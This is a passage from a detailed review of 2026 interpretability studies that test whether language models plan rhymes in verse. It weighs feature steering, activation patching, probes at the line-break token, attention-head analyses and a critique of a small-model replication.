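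The "rabbit" graph didn't explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku timed its rhyme. In Qwen3, the near-end-of-line features provide the timing, though Hanna and Ameisen don't explain what activates them. Because these features activate two to four tokens before a line break, they are themselves a modest kind of look-ahead, although they concern the line's length and not its rhyme. Gemma 2 9B seems to time its rhyme differently, since the two heads that *What's the plan?* identified attend to the first line at every token of the second.

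The wording of the couplet fits this account. In standard English the shadows "lay", which doesn't quite rhyme with "stayed". A model might write "laid" if the rest of the sentence were already fixed and the last word had to be a verb that rhymed. But people often confuse the two words, so the choice may have nothing to do with the rhyme.

### Replacing the rhyming sound

If Qwen3 plans its rhymes, the plan is most likely in the rhyming features at the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by replacing one couplet's features with those from another.

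To find rhyming features automatically, the researchers looked at the ten tokens that activate each feature most strongly. They counted it as a rhyming feature if the tokens were shorter than five characters, no more than five were the same word, and at least seven started with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. They report that most of the features this rule finds are rhyming features, but that it misses a fair number of them.

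For each couplet, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activations of the original rhyming features by −3. They then injected the rhyming features from a random couplet with a different rhyme, at seven times their original strength, and had the model write a new second line. They chose both multipliers by trial and error.

In the larger models, about 40 per cent of the new lines rhymed perfectly with the injected sound. When matching vowels also counted, the figure rose to about 60 per cent for Qwen3 14B. Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40 per cent with Qwen3 14B's normal rhyme rate of 60 per cent, and conclude that the model plans forward. This comparison is a little generous, because the normal rate covers all the first lines, whereas they intervened only on couplets that the model had already rhymed. On the other hand, the features that their rule missed were still promoting the old rhyme, which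 would have made the intervention less effective.

The result meets their condition for forward planning, because a representation at an early token causes a later rhyme. But, as with steering at the last word, a model that stores only the rhyme sound and chooses the rhyming word when it reaches it would respond the same way. Patching experiments in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) support this second explanation. Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters took their rhyme from the last word throughout, and patching the newline token had almost no effect.

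The swap did change more than the rhyme word. In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen count how many tokens the new line shares with the original before the two diverge. They compare this with ordinary random sampling, where lines can diverge by chance because the model doesn't always take its most likely token. In the 8B and 14B models, the swap made the lines diverge earlier than random sampling did, even though the model still took its most likely token at every step. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, the swap changed the lines no more than sampling did.

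So in the larger models, the rhyming sound affects some words before the end of the line. But an injection at seven times normal strength could change those words merely by disturbing the model. Injecting random features at the same strength would be a useful comparison. Hanna and Ameisen used random features as a control for "an accountant" but don't report one for couplets. The measure also stops at the first difference, so a line that only swaps "the" for "a" near the start can get the same score as a line rewritten to reach a new ending.

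### Whether the new line suits the new rhyme

Backward planning requires the earlier words to change in ways that help the rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the rhyme word from both the original second line and the one written during steering. They gave the model the usual first line followed by each incomplete second line, kept steering it towards the new rhyme, and checked whether it supplied a word with the new sound.

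Suppose the new sound is "-ight" and the steered model writes "Hope flickers in the darkest night" (an invented line). The test compares "Hope flickers where the shadows" with "Hope flickers in the darkest". If the model wrote "in the darkest" to set up an "-ight" word, it should produce an "-ight" word more often after that phrase than after "where the shadows".

They also gave the model both incomplete lines without steering to see how often it returned to the original rhyme. The table shows all four combinations.

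| Words before the ending | Steering | Rhyme they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the steered line | On | New | About 40% in the larger models |
| From the original line | On | New | About the same |
| From the original line | Off | Original | Near 100% |
| From the steered line | Off | Original | Near 60% |

The first two rows show the main result. The steered model produced the new rhyme about as often after words written without steering as after words written with steering. Any changes that steering made earlier in the line didn't make the new rhyme noticeably easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models show no strong backward planning in couplets.

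The last two rows are not clear evidence of planning, although the original rhyme came back far less often after the steered words, as if the model had written them to lead to a different word. Hanna and Ameisen had selected couplets that rhymed, so the near-perfect score for the original words was practically guaranteed. Any other wording would probably have done worse, even without steering. A better comparison would take a second unsteered line for the same first line, remove its last word and measure how often the original rhyme came back. If that figure was also near 60 per cent, the drop would not be evidence of planning.

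The 8B and 14B results lean slightly towards backward planning. After the steered words, these models produced the new rhyme somewhat more often and the original rhyme somewhat less often. If this test used the same 100 or so couplets per model as the graphs, a rate of 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test could easily miss a modest benefit.

The strength of the injection could also hide a benefit from the earlier words in the line. With the new rhyming features at seven times their usual strength, the model may produce a word with the right sound in almost any line, even if the earlier words don't prepare for it. Repeating the comparison at several strengths would show whether those words matter more when the injection is weaker.

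### "In the night"

Most of the Qwen3 14B graphs contain features for a sound, but a few contain features for a specific word. In one couplet, a feature that promotes "night" is active before the model writes "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen noticed that such features often appear when the rhyme word needs a few words leading up to it. They suspected that the model plans these phrases as a unit, even if it doesn't plan the whole line.

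To test this, they collected word-specific features from the couplet graphs and switched them on while the models continued 100 fragments from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The fragments were 5 to 15 tokens long and had nothing to do with rhyme. For each model, they used the ten words with the most of these features and set the features to three, five or seven times their original values.

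The researchers required each continuation to contain the target word, make sense up to that point, and change the words just before the target to suit it. A program checked for the word, and a Claude model judged whether the text made sense, agreeing with human labels on 80 of 100 examples. Claude's judgments of whether the wording had adapted proved unreliable, so they labelled 100 examples per model by hand.

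In one story, the model originally wrote that a girl named Mia "saw a cat and started to follow it". When the researchers switched on the "night" features, it wrote that she "saw a cat in the night". Features for "dream" produced phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream". Larger models wrote the target word more often. When they did so in a sensible sentence, they also adapted the wording more often. But even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10 per cent of the continuations met all three conditions. The results depended heavily on how strongly the researchers set the features, and such features appear in only a small minority of couplets.

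"In the night" and "recurring dream" are common phrases, so a "night" feature could promote "in the" simply because the words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may be how a model plans short phrases, by promoting familiar word sequences that end in the target. This seems a reasonable use of "planning", as long as readers don't take it to mean that the model composed a whole line around "night".

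The low success rate isn't strong evidence against planning, either. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar TinyStories test with the planning features from the "an accountant" task. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, even though the same features clearly helped choose the article in the original task. A feature may influence the words before its target word only in the kind of text where the model normally uses it, and children's stories are very different from couplets.

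### Two different tests of backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen3 couplets, whereas *What's the plan?* reports it in every model tested, including Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The two papers measure different things. In the regeneration test from *What's the plan?*, the model completes the second line without the first line or any steering, so it can use only the words already in the second line. Hanna and Ameisen keep both the first line and the steering, so the model already has the rhyming sound.

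The same line can therefore pass one test and fail the other. In the invented example, "Hope flickers in the darkest" makes "night" a likely ending even when the model isn't shown the first line. Suppose the model then chooses an "-ight" word 30 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent after "Hope flickers where the shadows". Under the regeneration test, this would be clear evidence of backward planning. But a model steered towards "-ight" might also end the original line with "bite" or "fight". If it chose an "-ight" word 42 per cent of the time after the steered words and 40 per cent after the original ones, Hanna and Ameisen's test would show almost no benefit.

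The reverse can happen too. "Hope flickers like a" can be followed by almost any singular noun, so a model that already has the "-ight" sound from the first line could easily finish with "light" or "kite". Without the first line, it would more likely write "candle" or "flame", and the regeneration test would show no preparation for "-ight".

The regeneration test measures whether the words of the line suggest a rhyme on their own, while Hanna and Ameisen's test measures whether rewriting those words helps a model that is already trying to produce the rhyme. The first test can give a positive result and the second a null result, particularly when many words fit the rhyme, because a line can favour one of those words without making the rhyme much easier to complete.

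The definitions differ in the same way. *What's the plan?* requires only that the words in between make the ending more likely. Hanna and Ameisen require a context that "licenses" the ending, meaning one that allows it. "An" allows "accountant" where "a" would be ungrammatical, but few openings to a line of verse rule out a rhyme so firmly, so their test is demanding for couplets. The regeneration test comes closer to testing whether a model shapes its line to lead to a rhyme, especially when steering has changed the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's result is still important because it suggests that this shaping contributes little to whether Qwen3 rhymes.

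Some of the disagreement could also come from the different interventions. *What's the plan?* adds a vector averaged from many lines, at whichever layer and token works best, while Hanna and Ameisen change a set of features they know to be incomplete. If their method transfers the rhyme less cleanly, it may also transfer less of whatever normally shapes the line.

Neither paper includes the other's test. Applying the regeneration test to Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines would be fairly easy and would show whether those lines point to the new rhyme at all. Until someone does this, the most plausible reading is that the rhyming sound influences the words before the end of a Qwen3 line, more so in larger models, but that the model relies mainly on finding a suitable word late.

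### Why planning might grow with scale

Hanna and Ameisen think planning appears late because it is hard to learn. The model has to represent a future word and also learn how that word should affect the text before it, which differs from task to task. Knowing to write "an" before "accountant" doesn't help a model lead up to "laid". Training favors whatever reduces prediction error, so a small model may use its limited capacity for simpler improvements first. A larger model also has room for planning, starting with the cases that are most common or matter most for its predictions.

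This would make planning piecemeal, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's other results. Qwen3 14B does well on "a" and "an" but only moderately on the Spanish articles "el" and "la", where they found few planning features. In a small test with ten Chinese sentences, they replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another, to see whether the model would change the measure word that Chinese puts before a noun. The swap produced the expected measure word about 20 per cent of the time in the smallest models and 52 per cent in the largest.

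The "an" task also gives some idea of what changes as models grow. The two smallest models rarely have active planning features. The 4B and 8B models have many when they correctly write "an" but notably fewer when they don't, and Qwen3 14B has many in both cases. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from activating the plan more reliably. Smaller models can fail even when they can work out the answer. In a similar task about counting animals, they would write "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

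Another possible reason is how models are trained. In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct token, whatever it predicted, a method called teacher forcing. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", and the model can go on to predict the noun. Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on an argument by Bachmann and Nagarajan, suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output could strengthen it, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

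This last idea would explain why further training might improve planning, but not why larger models plan more, since teacher forcing applies to models of every size. The evidence on further training is mixed. *What's the plan?* found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on its planning measures than base models. Hanna and Ameisen found that tuned Qwen3 models did better on "is" and "are", while base models did slightly better on "a" and "an". They attribute the difference to training data, since the "is" and "are" task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because instruction tuning also includes other kinds of training.

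The trend with size is based on five models from one family, and the evidence is much stronger for choosing an article than for writing a couplet. Jacopin nevertheless cites the trend to help explain why no plan was found at the newline in several small models, including Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B. The obvious next step for couplets would be to extend the graphs to models with more than 14 billion parameters. But Hanna and Ameisen could test Qwen3 32B only on its output, because no transcoders were available for it.

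## May 2026: which models use the rhyme stored at the line break

Ma and Rui used only linear probes and activation patching, which need no transcoders, so they could test Qwen3 32B and larger models. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline token predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than a probe at the next token. But patching the activations at the newline token redirected the rhyme in only one of the 14 models, Gemma 3 27B.

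Their paper, for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, defines a separate term for each of these two findings. A token carries a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the rhyme word substantially better there than at other tokens. A token is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its vector with one from a run with a different rhyme makes the model write that rhyme.

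### The rhyme is readable at the newline token

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets with varied subjects and rhymes for the probes. Ma and Rui removed the second lines, had each model write its own, and recorded the residual stream at every layer for the tokens around the line break. Each probe takes one of these vectors, h, and computes softmax(Wh + b), a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ma and Rui trained the probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last token of the model's line and tested them on the other 200. They counted how often the probe's top five guesses included the right token and how often the prediction rhymed according to a pronouncing dictionary.

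Probes at the last word of the first line and at the newline token were far more accurate than probes at any token of the second line. Accuracy at the last word peaked in the early layers and then declined, as expected if those layers still represent the word itself. The newline token has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information a probe finds there must have come from earlier in the text.

Ma and Rui compared models by the difference in accuracy between the newline token and the first token of the second line, at the layer where this difference was largest. In Gemma 3, it grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to eight billion parameters, it was too small to distinguish from zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

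The gap measures how concentrated the rhyme information is at the newline token, not how much the token holds. A small model that encoded the rhyme equally well at the newline token and at the token after it would have a gap of zero. The trend with size is therefore good evidence that larger models treat the newline token differently from its neighbours, but weaker evidence that small models have no information about the rhyme there.

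Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection, to predict tokens at various distances. At eight tokens ahead, these probes did no better than guessing from overall word frequencies. The rhyme word comes eight tokens after the newline token on average, and the couplet probes predict it much better than the Pile probes predict tokens at that distance.

As Ma and Rui acknowledge, the newline token may simply have picked up the sound of the last word, without anything later in the model using it. The control doesn't rule out this explanation, the simplest one, because a word in ordinary text rarely restricts the word eight tokens later, whereas "fright" at the end of a first line restricts the rhyme word to "night", "light" and a few dozen others.

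### Replacing one vector at a time

The patching experiment tests whether the model uses the information. It needs two prompts whose first lines end in words that don't rhyme. In one of the pairs, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," in one prompt and "She felt a sudden sense of fear," in the other. Both prompts also supply the opening of the second line, "and hoped that". The procedure for this pair is:

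1. Run the model on the "fear" prompt and save its vector at one token and one layer.
2. Run it on the "fright" prompt, and at the same token and layer, replace the vector with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish the line, 20 times with random sampling.
4. Count how many of the lines end in a word that rhymes with "fear".

Ma and Rui did this at the last word and at the newline token, for each layer separately, and averaged the results over five pairs. The other pairs were "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", and "grief" and "pain". The two words in a pair have similar meanings but very different sounds, so if the rhyme changes, a change of subject is unlikely to be the reason. This is an advantage over the Claude experiments that injected "green" or "mouse", where the new word also changed the subject.

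They tested whether the replacement vector had to come from a line with the other rhyme. Replacing the last word's vector with zeros, or with a vector from an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds, almost never produced the other rhyme in Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 27B. On the "fright" and "fear" pair, a vector from a line with the other rhyme produced it up to 90 per cent of the time in Qwen3 32B and up to 96 per cent in Gemma 3 27B.

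In another test, they replaced a token's vectors at all layers at once. The table shows the percentage of lines in which the model then wrote the other rhyme, with 100 lines per cell.

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline token replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 1 |
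| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Replacing the last word's vectors at every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other first line, because the two first lines in a pair differ only in that word. A model that rhymes well will therefore score high whichever token it later reads the rhyme from. The last-word scores are best read as a ceiling, roughly the rate at which each model rhymes with the other word without intervention. Replacing the newline token in Gemma 3 27B reaches about four fifths of that ceiling (67 out of 85).

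The ceiling for the two smallest Qwen3 models is too low for the test to show where they store rhymes. Qwen3 0.6B hardly ever rhymes, so it would score near zero at the newline token even if it stored every rhyme there.

Ma and Rui write that Gemma 3 27B is the only model whose confidence interval at the newline token excludes zero, but in their own figures the three Qwen3 models at 7 per cent have intervals from 3 to 14 per cent, which also exclude zero. This probably doesn't mean that those models use the newline token, because some lines will end in the other rhyme by chance. Qwen3 0.6B ended lines in the other rhyme more often when its newline token was replaced than when it effectively had the other first line as context.

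### The change around layer 30 in Gemma 3 27B

Patching one layer at a time narrows down where a model gets its rhyme. Replacing a token's vector at layer 20 can affect only what higher layers read from that token. If the patch works at a low layer but fails at a higher one, the model must have finished reading the relevant information between the two.

In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, replacing the last word's vector worked well in the early layers but became much less effective around layer 30. Replacing the newline vector became effective at about the same point and peaked at 63 per cent at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, in which the rhyme depends on the last word until about layer 30, and later tokens then get it mainly from the newline token.

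This explains why an early patch at the newline token fails. If a researcher replaces the newline vector at layer 10, the last word still represents "fright", and the layers around 30 then copy the sound of "fright" to the newline token. This handoff happens from layer to layer, so the model doesn't switch from using "fright" to using the newline token halfway through the line.

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, no handoff appeared. Patching the newline token had almost no effect at any layer, and Ma and Rui describe patching the last word as effective throughout. (It must fail at the very top, where no attention remains to read the changed vector.)

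The first words of the second line don't seem to store the rhyme either. When Ma and Rui replaced the vectors at those words in all layers at once, no model switched to the other rhyme. By elimination, most of these models probably get the sound from the last word of the first line each time they use it. This agrees with the mechanism Hanna and Ameisen found in the smaller Qwen3 models.

The 63 per cent estimate is rough. It comes from the best of many layers, where the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. Ma and Rui's confidence interval, which treats each of the five pairs as one observation, runs from 48 to 78 per cent. But they also repeated the experiment with steering vectors, using ten rhyme families and 100 training lines for each. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the newline token produced the new rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time across layers 30 to 40, while Qwen3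 32B and Llama 3.1 70B still responded only to steering at the last word. The handoff is therefore unlikely to be a result of the particular five word pairs chosen.

The near-zero results for the other models are harder to interpret because the unchanged last word still supplies the original rhyme. A model that used both tokens but gave more weight to the last word would also score close to zero. The results show only that the newline token cannot override the last word in these models.

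Even Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when *What's the plan?* blocked attention to its newline token. The same experiment on Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B would complement the patching. If these models rhymed just as well with attention blocked, that would be better evidence than a failed patch that they don't need the newline token.

### Five attention heads

Some attention heads in Gemma 3 27B must copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline token. Ma and Rui first replaced the output of one head at a time in layers 27 to 45 at the newline token and found no measurable effect.

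They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the newline token to the last word. Three heads attend almost entirely to that word, one in layer 30 with a weight of about 0.99 and two in layer 28 with weights of 0.97 and 0.95. Replacing the outputs of these three heads together had almost no effect. Replacing the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, made the model write the other rhyme 46 per cent of the time. Replacing more heads, up to ten, made little further difference.

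The jump between three and five heads suggests why single heads appeared not to matter. When a researcher changes one head, the others still carry the sound of "fright", so the model receives a weak signal for the new rhyme and a strong signal for the original. The changed heads may together have to outweigh the rest before the rhyme changes.

Ma and Rui ran a second version to check that the heads get the rhyme from the last word specifically. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's vector replaced by the one for "fear", and saved what each of the five heads then wrote to the newline token. They inserted these saved outputs into a fresh run of the "fright" prompt, leaving everything else, including the last word, unchanged. The model rhymed with "fear" 57 per cent of the time.

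Replacing the entire newline vector at the best layer gives 63 per cent, so the five heads recover 73 per cent of that effect in the first version and 90 per cent in the second. The paper's abstract reports the second figure. The more restricted intervention surprisingly did better, but with only five pairs of prompts, much of the difference may be noise. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the confidence interval for the recovered share extends past 100 per cent. The effect fell to 32 per cent when they used the top 15 heads. That is odd if the extra heads are merely irrelevant, and it makes the choice of exactly five look slightly favourable.

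The controls are stronger evidence than the percentage. Replacing randomly chosen heads never produced the other rhyme, however many Ma and Rui replaced, and neither did replacing a control set based on the comma at the end of the line. Replacing MLP outputs at the newline token had no effect either. These five heads clearly carry much of the rhyme information to the newline token, though the true share could be well below 90 per cent.

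These heads work one step earlier than the two heads *What's the plan?* identified in Gemma 2 9B, which carry the rhyme into the second line. The two sets suggest a complete route from the last word of the first line to the newline token, then to the end of the second line, but the evidence for each half comes from a different model.

### Where the rhyme is stored and what it influences

A rhyme can influence a model's line early even if the model stores nothing at the newline token, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemma 3 27B is the only one of the 14 models that plans its rhymes.

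One completion that Ma and Rui give for the "fright" prompt is "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Suppose that a model attends back to "fright" at every token of this line. Just before it writes "dawn", the "-ight" sound makes words that lead to "night" or "light", such as "dawn", a little more likely. The rhyme has then influenced the line four words before "night". Yet replacing the model's newline vector would have no effect, because the model gets the rhyme directly from "fright".

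Something like this seems to happen in the Qwen3 and Llama models in *What's the plan?*, where steering at the last word also changed the words leading up to the rhyme word. How much such changes help the rhyme is still disputed, and finding no planning site at the newline token doesn't settle the question.

Conversely, a model could copy the rhyme to the newline token and ignore it until the last word of the line. Ma and Rui supply the first few words of the second line and count only whether it ends in the right rhyme, so their results for Gemma 3 27B would look the same whether or not the model used the rhyme before the last word. The regeneration test in *What's the plan?* provides the evidence that this model chooses earlier words to lead up to its rhyme.

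The handoff also doesn't show that Gemma 3 27B has chosen a word. Any word that rhymes with "fear" counts as a success, so the newline vector may contain only the sound. Ma and Rui could test for a specific word by choosing first lines that rhyme with each other but lead to different endings, then checking whether the patch transfers that word. The moderate effect of steering between "night" and "light" at this model's newline token suggests that the handoff transfers mostly the sound.

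Still, a rhyme stored at the newline token is somewhat closer to a plan than one stored at the last word. The last word's vector has to represent "fright" anyway, but copying the sound to the newline token is an extra step, so the copied sound is a good candidate for information the model stores for later use.

### Size doesn't predict the planning site

In the patching results, use of the newline token does not consistently increase with model size, although the probe results improve with size in all three families. Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B but shows no handoff. Qwen3 32B also shows none, though its dimensions are almost the same as those of Gemma 3 27B (64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token, compared with 62 and 5,376).

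Within Gemma 3, the handoff appears only in the largest of the four models, so it may require somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters. But Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, also responds strongly to steering at the newline token, so an older, smaller model has a planning site that Gemma 3 12B lacks. Ma and Rui suggest that the site depends on a specific scale and architecture. That may be true, but they found it in only one of 14 models, which isn't enough to tell which features of a model matter.

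Tokenization may help explain why the models differ, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Ma and Rui's prompts, the first line ends in a comma. Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine the comma and the line break into one token, whereas Gemma 3 keeps them separate. In Gemma 3 27B, the newline token carries the rhyme and the comma doesn't. Perhaps a token that represents only a line break is a better place to store information about the line. However, the smaller Gemma 3 models divide the text in the same way and don't use the newline token. The example lines in *What's the plan?* also have no comma at the end, and newline steering still had little effect in Qwen3 and Llama.

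Instruction tuning is an even less likely cause. According to *What's the plan?*, steering at the newline token works in both the base and the tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so the planning site seems to form by the end of pre-training.

A model can rhyme well without using the newline token. Gemma 3 12B reached 90 per cent when its last word was replaced, the highest rate in the table, but patching its newline token had no effect. If copying the rhyme to the newline token brings little benefit, training may produce this copying in one model and not in another for reasons unrelated to capability. This also makes the failed newline patch on Claude Opus 4.6 less puzzling, because a newer and more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku needn't keep its rhyme in the same place.

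The copy of the rhyme at the newline token may still improve the line in ways that counting rhymes doesn't measure. *What's the plan?* reports that Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B did better than other models on its planning measures, but doesn't establish whether the newline token is the reason. Replacing the outputs of Ma and Rui's five heads with neutral values, then running the regeneration test on the resulting lines, would test more directly whether copying the rhyme to the newline token helps the model prepare for it.

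## April to September 2026: a small-model replication and its correction

In April 2026, Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reported the first replication outside Anthropic of the position sweep on the carrot couplet. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, injecting a new word had changed the ending only at the newline token. Jacopin ran a similar sweep on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and again found that the injection worked at a single token, but this was the last token in the prompt, just before the rhyme word. He notes this difference but still treats the result as a successful replication. In September he qualified that conclusion after a broader stress test, in which he found no sign of a stored rhyme at the newline token in any of the small models he tried.

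Both papers are preprints by a single author, who used one consumer graphics card and a few prompts. They are still worth examining because they show how a model that plans and one that doesn't can produce the same kind of graph.

### "And found a hidden passage"

Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when Jacopin gave it a single line of verse to answer, but it rhymed 78 per cent of the time when he put a finished couplet before that line. His four-line prompts therefore begin with a complete couplet, followed by a third line that sets a new rhyme and a fourth that stops just before its rhyme word. The relevant newline token comes after the third line.

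In Jacopin's main example, the last two lines are "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". The expected rhyme is a word such as "out" or "shout". He suppressed two features for "-out" words and injected a feature for "around", one token position at a time, and measured the probability that the model would write "around" next. The probability stayed at about one in 20 million at 31 of the 32 positions but jumped to 0.457 at the last one, the space after "passage".

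Graphed, this result has the same shape as the one from Claude, a flat line with one spike, but the spike is in a different place. In Claude it was at the line break, several words before the rhyme word, so something had to carry the change to the end of the line. In Gemma, injecting "around" at the corresponding line break, six tokens before the end of the prompt, did nothing. The spike appeared only at the token from which the model predicts its next word. A feature that makes "around" more likely as the next word will have its largest effect there in almost any model, whether or not the model plans rhymes.

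The April paper called this last token the "planning site", which made the two results sound more alike than they were. Jacopin also wrote that his rates matched the roughly 70 per cent that Anthropic reported, though the figures measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of poems in which the model ended its line on the injected word. Jacopin tried 136 combinations of prompt and injected word on Gemma and counted those in which the effect was largest at the last token, which were 95, or 70 per cent. The injected word reached a probability of at least 0.1 in only nine of the 136.

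### Claims that depended on the position

Jacopin uses "prolepsis", from the Greek for "anticipation", for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer in its early layers, attention heads sustain the commitment, and no later layer corrects it. Much of the evidence for this pattern in verse becomes weaker once the token that produces the effect is the last one.

The April paper identified an attention head in layer 21 of Gemma that supposedly carries the decision from the planning site to the output. If the model makes its prediction from the planning site itself, it doesn't need a head to carry the decision. Jacopin also took this measurement at position 23 instead of 31, which is the word "about" if you count the tokens of the prompt. The head gives "about" 32 per cent of its attention normally and 27 per cent after the intervention. It may well be a head that fetches the rhyming sound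 from the last word, like those that other researchers found in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3. But a five-point drop in attention on one prompt doesn't show that the head carries a decision, and Jacopin didn't disable it to see whether the rhyme got worse.

He also concluded that a plan is visible only with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because six other methods, including steering vectors and activation patching, had failed to change Gemma's rhyme. The failures have simpler causes, which he explains in his appendix. He counted a success only if one particular word became the model's top prediction, and several of the methods injected the new rhyme without suppressing the old one. Both *What's the plan?* and Ma and Rui redirected rhymes in small models without any transcoder. They intervened at the last word of the first line and counted any word with the new sound as a success.

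The claim about commitment rests on only ten couplets. Jacopin made Gemma skip some of its layers and counted how many couplets rhymed. Two rhymed with all layers in place and none rhymed without layers 22 to 25, which he took as evidence that those layers are necessary for commitment. But a drop from two to zero out of ten could easily be chance. Skipping only layers 24 and 25 raised the count to eight, a much larger change, which suggests Gemma can rhyme better than its normal output shows.

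To test whether Gemma could reverse a commitment, he injected "around" as before and then injected a feature for "back" in the last three layers. Even at twice the strength, the probability of "back" never rose above about one in 70,000, and "around" became slightly more likely. He concluded that the model couldn't reverse its commitment. However, the "around" feature writes to every layer from 22 to 25, so he was still pushing the model towards "around" in the layers where he injected "back". The test may only show that one injection was better targeted than the other.

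Jacopin also suggested that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. Llama 3.2 1B has 16, and in his tests rhyme words appeared in its intermediate layers but faded before the last one. He calls this a hypothesis because Llama and Gemma differ in much more than depth. It is hard to reconcile with a result from Ma and Rui. When they replaced the last word of a line, their Llama model of the same size rhymed with the new word 59 per cent of the time. Llama's poor rhyming in Jacopin's tests may have been due more to his prompts than to its depth.

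### Finding features by what they write

The September test covers four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: the two from April and the two smallest Qwen3 models. Jacopin used six public cross-layer transcoders and ran the sweep on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. He separated three claims that the April paper had combined, namely that an injection works at only one token, that this token is the newline, and that the newline holds a representation of the coming rhyme.

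Anthropic's researchers had found the "rabbit" features by tracing back from the word the model wrote. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders, so he worked in the opposite direction:

1. For each feature, take the vector it adds to the residual stream and compare it with the vector for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Keep the feature if the closest token is a complete English word.
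3. Look up the word in a pronouncing dictionary and group the features by rhyme.

For one Gemma transcoder, this meant comparing about 426,000 features with 257,000 tokens. Only 287 features passed the second step, and they yielded 35 groups of rhyming words. One group contains "found", "round", "around" and "ground".

This search tends to find features that make the model say a word immediately. In the carrot couplet, the planned-word features were ordinary "rabbit" features, which influenced the ending through separate "say rabbit" features. Jacopin's method would find features like "say rabbit" much more easily than features like "rabbit". He acknowledges that searching by output rather than by attribution can lead to different conclusions, even when the intervention is otherwise the same.

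Many of the features he found are also in the last few layers, which limits what they could do at a line break. A change at the newline token can affect later tokens only if attention in a higher layer reads it. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0 to 25. The "around" feature is in layer 22, so only three layers of attention come after it. For Gemma's larger transcoder, with 2.5 million features, the main injected word was "can", and its feature is in layer 25. No attention follows that layer, so injecting the feature at the newline token can change only the next token, however the model normally produces its rhymes. In Llama, only one layer of attention comes after the injected feature for "that".

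A failed injection at the newline token is therefore weak evidence against a plan. In some combinations, the transformer's design practically guarantees that the injection will fail.

### One effective token in seven combinations

Each of the seven sweeps had one clear peak, at the final prompt token in six and within the last two tokens in the other. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 earlier combinations of prompt and injected word on Gemma and Llama. He detected an effect in 247 of them, and it was always largest at the final token.

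The size of the effect varied widely. In only two of the seven combinations did the injected word become likely enough to matter to a reader, with a probability of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. Its highest probability was 0.009 in one Qwen3 combination and never exceeded five in a million in the other four.

To test whether the position of the peak was meaningful, Jacopin repeated the sweep with randomly chosen features and with random directions of the same length. The random features also had their strongest effect at the final token, where each raised the probability of the word it most promotes, but only to 0.003 at most. None had any effect at a line break, and none raised the probability of the original target word above 0.00007.

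This control shows that the location of the peak comes from the position rather than the feature, since practically anything added at the final token changes the next word. The height of the peak does depend on the feature, so the features for "around" and "that" do promote those words. When Jacopin ran the same procedure on a Gemma with random weights, the large spike disappeared, so the software alone did not produce it.

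The random control would have been just as useful on Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model's peak was at the newline token, where random features do nothing in small models, so it can't have the same explanation. But nobody has reported whether a random feature at that token in Claude would also affect the end of the line.

Suppression was also a problem, because all the features that Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at the final token. Setting an inactive feature to a negative value removes nothing and adds the opposite of the feature's vector, which is another injection. The Claude experiment was persuasive because it suppressed a planned-word feature that the model itself had activated, so none of the seven combinations replicates it in that respect.

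### Looking for rhyme features at the line break

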